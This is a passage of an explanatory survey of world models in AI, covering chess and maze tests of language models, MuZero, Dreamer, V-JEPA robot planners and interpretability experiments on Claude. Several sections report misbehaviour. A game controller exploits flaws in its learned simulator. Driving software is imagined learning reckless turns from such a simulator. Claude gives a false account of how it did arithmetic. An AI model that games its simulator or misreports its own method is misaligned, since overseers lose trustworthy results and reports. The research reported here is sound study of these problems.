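The shortest training routes average about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of trips include at least one. The share of valid trips fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour usually made a trip invalid.

Detours made the two navigation models trained on shortest routes fail, but the model trained on random walks performed well until detours replaced most of its turns. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) wrongly reports that all the models failed. The map with impossible streets came from the random-walk model, so an incoherent map does not always make a system fragile. The detour test is a better guide than the map to how the model would perform on altered routes.

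### Othello boards and seating plans

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the two original Othello networks. The network trained on random games did well on both measures and played almost perfectly when the researchers replaced some of its moves, while the one trained on championship games did poorly on both measures and failed once moves were replaced. Champions rarely play bad moves, so training a network to imitate them does little to teach it the difference between a bad move and an illegal one. The measures treat a legal move as one the network rules out if the network gives it a low probability, so part of the low score may reflect good imitation.

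They also tested eight language models from 2024 and earlier on seating puzzles, in which three people sit in three seats and the model receives statements about who sits where. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1, C is in seat 3" describe the same arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21. The best score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights. The result mainly shows that a model can solve these puzzles without reliably tracking which arrangements remain possible.

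### Chess opponents that look for illegal replies

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for cases in which a network fails, rather than averaging over random cases. They call a network *sound* if it never chooses an illegal move after a legal sequence. This definition needs no probability threshold, and a single counterexample disproves soundness.

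One study trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million weights, on lists of chess moves, using six sets of games and four training methods. Each transformer then played Black from 1,000 openings taken from its own training games. White always played legal moves and won if Black ever made an illegal one. White's strongest strategy was to look one move ahead and choose the move after which the transformer gave the highest probability to some illegal reply.

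For networks trained in the ordinary way, which picked each token at random from their four most probable, the attacks succeeded in these shares of games:

| Training games | White plays at random | White seeks illegal replies |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| 2 million random | 88.6% | 99.5% |
| 10 million random | 70.3% | 95.8% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| 8 million by chess engines | 32.6% | 78.7% |
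| 16 million by people online | 24.6% | 65.4% |

Networks trained on the three largest sets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. But even small error rates add up over a game. A network that chose legal moves 99.9% of the time would make at least one illegal move in about 5% of games in which it moved 50 times, even if its opponent was not trying to cause one.

The networks trained on human games look more reliable than those trained on random games, the opposite of the pattern in taxi routes and Othello. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the human-game networks played sensible moves and so kept the game in familiar positions. They tested this by starting games with random legal moves. Against the strongest attacker, the human-game network had failed in about 39% of games when it always played its most probable move. The failure rate rose to 67% after 20 random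 moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60.

The network therefore succeeded partly because the positions were familiar. But the network trained on 10 million random games failed in 97% of games even when they began from openings familiar to it, so random training did not give chess networks the clear advantage it gave the taxi network. The comparison is uneven, because imitating random play also leads to stranger positions.

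Another training method rewarded the networks for giving equal probability to all legal choices. It was meant to teach the rules directly, but the networks failed more often, especially once games ran past 150 moves, the longest in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks lack a representation of the board independent of the game's length. There may be a simpler cause, because their GPT-2 networks learn separate numbers for each position in a sequence, and training never adjusts the numbers for positions it has not reached.

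The researchers also trained probes to read the board from each network's last layer. An attacker that tried to confuse the probe was often weaker than one that moved at random. When the probe-based attacker did provoke an illegal move from a network trained on one of the large sets, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too, so the activations still contained the information that could have prevented the error. The researchers conclude that most of the networks do not use the board that the probe reads. That conclusion holds for the last layer, but a test of the chess networks' middle layers might give a different answer, because Othello networks use the board in their middle layers even though they ignore edits to it in the last.

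### One maze in two formats

A person who understands a maze can solve it from a drawing or from a list of its passages. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, used this idea to test four commercial language models. A small maze in their two formats would look like this, with S for the start, E for the end and # for a wall:

```
list:   (0,0)-(0,1)   (0,1)-(1,1)   (1,1)-(1,2)   (1,2)-(2,2)

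grid:   S . #
        # . .
        # # E
```

The researchers used 50 mazes of each size and asked for the shortest path. With instructions to reason step by step and no solved examples, the models gave the expected path this often:

| Model | 5×5, list | 5×5, grid | 7×7, list | 7×7, grid | 9×9, list | 9×9, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% | 42% | 14% |
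| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

Three of the models did much better with the list, while GPT-5 mini did poorly with both formats. The prompt mattered as much as the format. Without the instruction to reason step by step, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of the 5×5 mazes in list form and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 8%.

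Li and colleagues conclude that the models do not develop robust spatial world models. The scores rule out an ability that works equally well in any format, but they don't show why the models fail. The list gives every passage explicitly, whereas a model that reads the grid as a line of text must first work out which characters lie above which others. All four models scored within eight percentage points of each other on each size of grid, which may mean they share a difficulty in reading it.

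The study also tested whether models reuse what they have worked out. When the last of four questions repeated the first, Gemini wrote out its whole search again, while Claude sometimes referred to its earlier analysis. A system with a good map might also repeat a calculation, even though doing so is inefficient. In another test, models compared distances between the corners and the centre, and the researchers looked for an improvement on the third question. But that question involved two distances that the first two questions hadn't covered, so even a model with a perfect memory would have had new work to do.

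### Counting pulleys

A behavioural test can also identify the shortcut a model uses. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) adapted a pulley problem psychologists use to study how people picture machines. A pulley system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 2, a person pulls half as hard but draws in twice as much rope. The advantage depends on how the pulleys are arranged as well as how many there are. A single pulley fixed to the ceiling only changes the direction of the pull, whereas one attached to the weight can halve the force.

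The researchers described 810 pulley systems in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, and gave four models the code without the picture. Some systems had extra pulleys that only redirected the rope. The models gave the right mechanical advantage, a whole number from 1 to 5, in 23% to 26% of trials, slightly better than the 20% expected from guessing. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys and hardly changed with irrelevant details such as the height of the ceiling. For every model except GPT-4o, estimates did not rise with the true advantage after controlling for the number of pulleys and other visible features.

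Counting pulleys is a reasonable way to estimate mechanical advantage, since systems with more pulleys usually have a greater advantage. To test whether the models also represented how the parts were connected, Robertson and Wolff paired working systems with broken ones that had the same number of parts. The models picked the working system 81% of the time when the broken one had its parts scattered at random. In another test, the broken systems looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. The two models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were right 55% and 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

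The matched pairs help separate counting from understanding. An average score on ordinary pulley problems would have mixed the two, because both often lead to the same answer. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result describes a shortcut in those systems and does not measure the ability of current ones.

### Language models as simulated worlds

A more direct way to test a transition model is to give a system a situation and an action and have it predict the result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, did this in five text environments. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent might open a drawer, and the simulator must describe what is inside. The researchers compared existing models with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model that they fine-tuned on tens of thousands of records of an agent's actions and their results. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the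 real response exactly:

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 18% | 49% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 59% | 57% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

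Li and colleagues interpret the improvement from three examples as evidence that language models already know how these worlds work. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning the expected wording. GPT-5's score on SciWorld rose from 13% to 49%, and three examples can hardly have taught it that much science. The fine-tuned results show that a small language model can learn a good transition model of a limited world from data, but they don't show that it had one before fine-tuning.

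Small errors could still build up over a long task. To test this, the researchers let seven agents work inside the simulator and then replayed their actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as the agents did when working directly in the real environment. The figure was 91% for SciWorld and 92% for TextWorld, but 67% for WebShop, where the simulator had to invent search results. When the simulation started with real search results, the figure for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 56% to nearly 100%, because the simulator had learned how the shop works but had lacked information about its stock.

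The variety of training data mattered here too. When the SciWorld simulator was trained only on GPT-4o's actions, the figure for the weaker GPT-4o mini was 49%, because GPT-4o mini did things that GPT-4o rarely tried. The figure rose to 81% when the simulator was trained on the same number of records split among four agents. Like the taxi network trained on shortest routes, the first simulator was trained mostly on competent behaviour and did worse on behaviour that departed from it.

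An agent can use such a simulator to check an irreversible action before taking it. In WebShop, where a purchase ends the task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 35% when it could first check a purchase in the simulator up to ten times. Raising the limit on checks did not help every agent. GPT-5's success rate rose from 51% to 54% with up to four checks but was only 51.5% with up to fifty.

Li and colleagues also report a 15% gain on SciWorld for agents that learned to predict the environment before learning to act in it, compared with agents that skipped the prediction stage. This comparison cannot show that accurate prediction caused the gain, because most of the benefit remained when Che and colleagues rewarded household agents for matching unrelated observations.

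### Games without instructions

Simulated kitchens and shops resemble things that language models have read about, but the games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar. They come with no stated rules or goal, so players must infer both, and people can solve all of them.

Scores have risen quickly. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. The result depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard set-up lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while a provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these scores:

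| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, wrote the mechanics of each game in its notes as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its actions. It also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, which a lucky or exhaustive search would be unlikely to achieve. The notes contain an explicit state representation and transition model in text, but they don't show whether the activations contain them too.

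A system can work this way without the strongest model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents, built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that test guesses about a game with short series of actions. The agents record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access.

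The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, accepts that GPT-6 Astra builds them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he says the key unknown is how robust this ability is, and he expects the model to have more trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. The games give firm feedback and have rules that a player can write down in full, so high scores on them do not establish how robust the ability is in such tasks.

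### Human errors, formats and unused models

The taxi, chess and maze studies include no human participants for comparison, and Robertson and Wolff report no human scores on their pulley problems. These results therefore can't show that the models did worse than people would. A common reply to a failed test is that people fail too, and few people could follow a long chess game from a list of squares without ever choosing an illegal move.

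This reply counts against the conclusion that a system with such errors has no world model at all, since people make similar errors and nobody concludes that about them. The errors still count as failures, because someone who answers by counting pulleys is not using an accurate model of the machine either. On ARC-AGI-3, where human scores exist, the comparison no longer favours people as it did with earlier models.

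Another reply is that the format of the test causes the failures. This is convincing for the ARC games, where changing the surrounding software raises GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 percentage points. OpenAI reports that in one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. Format may also explain much of the gap in the mazes. It does not explain the taxi results, because the networks received their routes in the same format they were trained on.

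A system may also have a model that it does not use. This may be true of the taxi networks, since probes could read the car's location from them. In tests of adaptive world modelling, language models represented a grid of words but failed to use that representation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could also explain their maze results. The resulting errors may look the same whether the information is missing or unused, but the remedies differ. A network that lacks the information needs different training data, while a change to the prompt or the set-up may be enough for one that has it but does not use it.

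One illegal chess move is enough to refute a claim of perfect recovery. Behavioural tests alone cannot prove such a claim in a world too large to test completely, or show whether correct answers come from a compact model or from many narrow rules. They can make particular shortcuts implausible, as the pulley pairs were meant to do. Success at an unfamiliar game makes memorised answers a poor explanation, but the rules a model writes down may still not determine its moves. Researchers could test this by changing a rule in the model's notes and checking whether its next move changes to match.

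## AI systems built with a separate world model

Engineers can build the transition model as a separate component, train it on what happens after each action, and make the agent use it to choose actions. This avoids relying on a language model to follow the rules it writes down. In these systems, "world model" means a state representation and a transition model together.

### How the agent chooses an action

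Suppose an agent plays a game in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at it. An encoder turns the latest picture into a state representation. The transition model then predicts the state that would follow if the agent stepped left, stood still or stepped right. A scoring rule rates each predicted state, for example by whether the player is still alive, and the agent takes the action with the best score. The cycle repeats with the next picture. Many agents predict several steps ahead but carry out only the first action before predicting again from a new picture, which limits how far errors can build up.

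Ha and Schmidhuber used a game of this kind and another in which the player drives a car. Their agent doesn't compare candidate actions as it plays. In the driving game, its controller computes the action *a* directly from the code for the current frame, *z*, and the recurrent network's memory, *h*:

*a* = *W*[*z h*] + *b*

The recurrent network uses *h* to predict the next frame, so *h* contains information about what is likely to happen. With *z* alone, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners, scoring 632 on average. Adding *h* raised the average to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game.

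For the fireball game, they trained the controller inside the world model. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained the recurrent network to predict the next frame and whether the player would die in it. The network then replaced the game, and an evolutionary search looked for controller weights that kept the player alive as long as possible.

### Errors that an agent can exploit

In early runs, the controller found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the player could move in a way that made it vanish. These tricks don't work in the real game. The simulator had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable for movements that random play seldom produces. The controller also had access to the simulator's memory, which made the errors easier to find.

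Ha and Schmidhuber responded by raising the simulator's *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of the next frame. They measured how many time steps the player survived on average, up to a maximum of 2,100:

| Temperature | In the simulator | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

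A player that acts at random survives about 210 steps, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. At the lowest temperature, where the simulated game was least random, the monsters never fired. The controller scored almost perfectly in that simulation but slightly worse than random in the real game. More randomness made it harder for the controller to exploit flaws in the simulation, but too much made the simulated game hard to learn from. Survival varied widely from round to round (the best average has a standard deviation of 556), so the table gives only a rough idea of the ideal temperature.

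Even without such loopholes, choosing the plan with the highest predicted score often means choosing one that the model has overrated. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the top-scoring plan will be overrated by 2.5 points. With 1,000 plans, it will be overrated by 3.2 points. A more thorough search can therefore make decisions worse if the model is inaccurate.

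### MuZero: predicting only what planning needs

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, plans with the real rules. Its successor, MuZero, learns a substitute for them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three connected functions:

```
state 0             = encode(observations so far)
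reward k, state k   = dynamics(state k-1, action k)
policy k, value k   = predict(state k)
```

The policy gives a probability for each next move, and the value estimates the eventual result. To train the functions, the researchers take a stretch of actual play and run the model for five steps with the same actions. They adjust the weights so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the values match the later results, and the policies match the moves that a search preferred. The training never compares the internal state with the real board or screen, so MuZero's states can omit anything that makes no difference to these predictions, such as scenery in a video game.

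When it plays, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures, using 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. At each point in the tree, it follows the action with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average result predicted so far for action *a*, and *P*(*a*) is its probability under the policy. *N* is the total number of visits to actions at this point, *n*(*a*) is the number of visits to *a*, and *c* is about 1.25. The second term is larger for actions that the search has rarely tried, and it is proportional to the policy's probability for each action. If the search has tried two actions equally often, the second term is ten times larger for an action with a probability of 0.5 than for one with 0.05.

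MuZero matched AlphaZero's play without being given the rules. It also beat the best earlier Atari agent, which had no transition model, in 42 of 57 games. In Go, the learned model was as useful as the real rules even when the search lasted ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, searching beyond about 100 simulations brought no further improvement.

This success doesn't mean that MuZero has an accurate model of the whole game. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied 80 agents trained on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The agents' models predicted rewards well for a few steps of the agent's usual behaviour. Their errors grew with the number of steps and were larger for sequences of actions that the agent seldom chose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, an agent's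 model from early in training was also poor at evaluating the better strategies that the agent learned later, so searching with that model would have been a poor way to discover them.

He and colleagues then removed the policy's guidance, so that the search explored all actions evenly, and replaced the value predictions with random play inside the model. This search failed completely in the spacecraft and Breakout tasks. When they restored the policy's guidance but kept the random play, planning beat the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks but not in Breakout. Normal MuZero played much better with planning than without it in all three tasks, so some of that advantage may come from the value predictions. The policy also reduces the effect of the model's errors, because it keeps the search near familiar behaviour, where the model's predictions are most accurate.

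In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the search in five games. Larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku (five in a row), but scores in the Atari games Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. In Go, some predicted values were too high and others too low, so averaging them cancelled much of the error. The Atari models were less accurate, and Guei and colleagues suggest that their accumulated errors eventually made the search less reliable.

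### Dreamer: practising in imagined experience

Like Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball agent, the Dreamer agents use their world models mainly to train a policy on imagined experience. The policy can then act without a search. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, which was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings. It still had to learn by playing the real game, and similar practice in the real world would be slow and dangerous for a robot.

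*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learns only from recordings, in this case 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, with their mouse and keyboard actions. One network compresses each frame, and another predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's actions. The researchers then add outputs that predict rewards and imitate the players' actions. In the last stage, the world model, with its weights fixed, generates continuations of recorded situations, and the policy learns to choose actions that lead to higher predicted rewards.

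Several design choices make the simulator harder to exploit. The frame predictor isn't given the policy's current task, so an instruction to find diamonds can't make it more likely to predict one. Hafner and colleagues trained the policy to imitate successful stretches of play, but they trained the frame predictor on all kinds of play, since training it only on successes would have made the simulator too optimistic. They also penalised the policy for straying far from the human players' behaviour.

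Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed, 29% of the time and found a diamond in only about seven games (0.7%). No earlier agent trained only on recordings had found one. Most of the model's knowledge came from the video rather than the recorded actions. When trained on all the video but only 100 hours of actions, the model kept at least 85% of the benefit of having every action, on two measures of image accuracy.

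### V-JEPA: predicting in an abstract space

Dreamer's compressed frames retain enough detail to reconstruct the picture, but a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022, never has to produce pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) explain in *V-JEPA 2* that a model that predicts pixels has to account for unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA can ignore such details and represent what it can predict, such as the path of a moving object.

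Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each video, and the network had to predict an encoder's representation of the hidden patches from the visible ones. If the encoder gave every video the same representation, every prediction would trivially be correct. To prevent this, they took the targets from a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's and which the prediction error doesn't adjust directly.

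Video alone doesn't teach the network what a robot's commands do. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new transition model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. It predicts the representation of the next frame from the current one, the arm's position and its movement. To act, the robot receives a picture of the goal and looks for the movement that minimises

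| predicted representation − representation of the goal |

The system samples 800 movements, keeps the best, samples new ones around them, and repeats this ten times. It then makes the resulting movement and looks again. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 cm because the model's training data contained few larger ones.

They compared this planner with Octo, which outputs actions directly, and with a planner that used Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator. In one of their two laboratories, the arm succeeded this often in ten trials per task:

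| System | Reach a point | Grasp cup | Grasp box | Pick and place cup | Pick and place box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Cosmos | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 100% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each movement, compared with four minutes for Cosmos, even though Cosmos considered only a tenth as many candidates. V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking and placing objects than at grasping alone, even though the arm has to grasp an object before it can place it. Ten trials are too few for precise success rates, and the tasks also used different goals. For picking and placing, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, so they did part of the long-range planning themselves. They also tried several camera positions before finding one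 that worked well.

### Robot results from 2026

RoboJEPA, from Meta, does without the intermediate pictures. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained transition models with up to 8 billion weights on data from 12 kinds of robot, using a newer V-JEPA encoder. On a real arm, they also tested two vision-language-action models, π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, which generate actions from camera images and a written instruction:

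| System | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Zholus and colleagues caution that the two kinds of system aren't directly comparable, since their goals and training differ. They suspect that the vision-language-action models did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in the robot data used to fine-tune them. The planner doesn't depend on wording in this way, but it was worse at the longest task, where prediction errors have more time to build up.

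Training on longer predictions helps with this. In a simulated kitchen, the robot arm had to reach a point behind an appliance, so moving straight towards the goal left it stuck. When models were trained to predict only two steps from their own outputs, larger ones were often no better than smaller ones. With ten-step training and sharper images, performance rose steadily with the amount of computing used in training. Moving the arm required the least computing, followed by carrying an object and then avoiding an obstacle. Pushing an object to a target required about a hundred times as much as moving the arm.

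Other groups have improved the scoring rule and the state representation. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) replaces the distance to the goal with a learned score. On a real arm, this system completed 85 of 100 trials when given a picture of the goal and 94 when given typed instructions. A system that used the same data but ordinary training and the distance score completed 60 from a goal picture. Both systems had trained on 200 recordings from that arm, an advantage V-JEPA 2-AC did not have in its trials.

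*Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises the representation by object instead of by image patch. It reports 86.1% success in a robot-arm planning test, compared with 35.2% for a V-JEPA 2.1 planner. Changing only the transition model in the V-JEPA 2.1 planner raised its success rate to 58.3%, so nearly half of the improvement didn't require the object-based representation.

### Interactive video models

An interactive video model responds to a player's controls by generating what the player would see next. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 does this for a wide range of scenes. In 2026, Google added Street View to Project Genie. According to *Dream machine* (2026), this lets users generate simulations of real places and move around in them.

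Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, built a driving simulator on Genie 3. Engineers can use a simulator like this to test driving software without using real roads, and the simulator doesn't have to choose any actions itself. The fireball game shows the danger of relying on such a simulator. If simulated drivers gave way more often than real ones, a reckless turn would look safe, and software trained in the simulator might learn to make it.

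A realistic picture is weak evidence that a model follows the rules of the world it shows. A better test makes success depend on those rules. Hafner and colleagues had a person try 16 tasks inside video models of Minecraft, such as building a wall and riding a boat:

| Model | Length of memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 s | 0 |
| Oasis, small | 1.6 s | 0 |
| Oasis, large | 1.6 s | 5 |
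| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 s | 14 |

After the player placed a few blocks, the large Oasis model filled in big structures that nobody had built. This was a plausible way for the video to continue, but it didn't follow from the player's action. Dreamer 4 made fewer errors of this kind, though items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. The researchers couldn't include Genie 3 in the comparison because its controls only move the camera and trigger one general "interact" action. They wrote in 2025 that Genie 3 and similar models still had difficulty simulating the precise physics of objects in contact.

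Minecraft also doesn't follow real physics, since most of its blocks stay in the air when a player removes the ones below. A robot is a more realistic test, because a planner that mispredicts contact will drop the cup. Cosmos failed every trial with the cup, but it also evaluated far fewer movements than V-JEPA 2-AC, so wrong predictions about physics can't explain all the failures.

### The dispute over language models

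LeCun left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. He thinks a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. The ability he wants from a world model is "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026).

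Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) make the case in more technical terms in *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey*. Text consists of discrete tokens, while the physical world is continuous and has far more dimensions. They add that language models generally lack a lasting record of the world's state, reason poorly about causes and struggle with long plans. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that language models don't always struggle with long plans, at least when they can keep notes. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 don't involve the forces that make a cup hard to pick up.

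Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, also wants AI to go beyond text, but her target differs from LeCun's. She writes that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn the statistical structure of space and time. Her examples include how light falls on a surface, how objects respond to force, and how a garden looks from an angle that no camera has captured. To render the garden from a new angle, a model must represent the leaves, which a JEPA can ignore. A robot walking through the garden may need only the path and the obstacles.

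The opposing view is that transformers trained on text, or on text and images, already learn most of what an agent needs. Li, Wang and colleagues argued this for text environments in *From Word to World*. Developers of vision-language-action models rely on a similar assumption for robots when they fine-tune a network trained on text and images to produce movements. A network may also learn to plan without a separate module, as the Sokoban agent did. The theorem on general agents implies that a sufficiently capable agent encodes a transition model even without such a module.

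The Dreamer 4 paper makes one of the more direct comparisons, between policies that started from different networks and were trained to imitate the same Minecraft players. A policy built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, did better than one trained from scratch, so general knowledge carried over. A policy built on Dreamer's world model did better still, even before it practised in imagination. The test favours the world model, however, because it had already learned to predict Minecraft video.

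The two approaches can also work together. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) reports that adding V-JEPA 2's representations to a basic vision-language-action model raised its success rate by 7.4% on one set of simulated robot tasks. The combined model uses V-JEPA 2's state representation but doesn't search through predicted futures.

An agent that plans explicitly can use a language model to make its predictions. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes an agent that proposes three actions on a computer screen. A model that reads text and images describes three possible futures for each action and scores each future ten times. The agent takes the action with the highest average score. This brings little benefit when the agent also has a tutorial for the task, because a good tutorial already gives the next step.

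### Inspecting the predictions

A separate transition model lets engineers inspect an agent's predictions about what will happen. They can compare these predictions with real outcomes and reject a plan before the agent carries it out. They can also give the agent a new goal without retraining the transition model, as happens when the robot planners receive a new picture. But the predictions are lists of numbers that someone has to translate into a form people can understand.

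Guei and colleagues trained a decoder together with MuZero to turn its internal states into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, the pictures stayed accurate for several imagined moves and then blurred. They also blurred after impossible moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, so a blurred picture can be a sign that the search has reached states unlike those in training. In Breakout, the decoder often left out the ball. MuZero may not have represented the ball clearly, or the decoder may have missed it because it covers only a few pixels.

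Adding the decoder made no consistent difference to how well MuZero played, but training it shaped MuZero's internal states, so the states of an ordinary MuZero, without a decoder, may be harder to read. RoboJEPA's developers avoided this problem by training their decoder separately, on the frozen encoder's output. But their decoder is itself a video generator that receives one predicted frame in four and generates the three in between, so a smooth video of the gripper closing on a cup may show motion that the world model never predicted.

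## Changing the internal representations of deployed language models

A released language model has no separate transition model whose predictions an engineer could look up, so researchers have to work with its activations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published most of the experiments below. These experiments mainly use interventions to test the model's representations of state, such as an unstated fact, a planned word or the model's own situation.

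### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might infer Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to find out which.

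A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so its activity is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute network that approximates Claude's computation with 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much the active features contributed to one another and to the answer, and drew the result as a graph. The graph describes the substitute, which copies Claude imperfectly, so the researchers treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself.

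The graph for the Dallas prompt showed the two-step route alongside a shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from the same question about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer, so Claude must have been using a representation of the state. The edit doesn't show how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer.

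In a medical example, Claude came closer to inferring a hidden state of the world. It was told about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should check. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active even though the prompt didn't name it. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude's top answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gall-bladder disorders it had also represented. This was a textbook case, and on similar prompts Claude seemed to use many heuristics in parallel, some less medically sound than others.

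Claude's arithmetic also combines narrow rules. To add 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in some citations, where Claude predicts a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A narrow rule can therefore be useful in many settings. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. They found no such step in its features, so a model's explanation of its own method may be wrong even when its answer is right.

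### Planning a rhyme

Claude also represents words it has not yet written. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the probability of the final word changed only if they made the edit at the line break.

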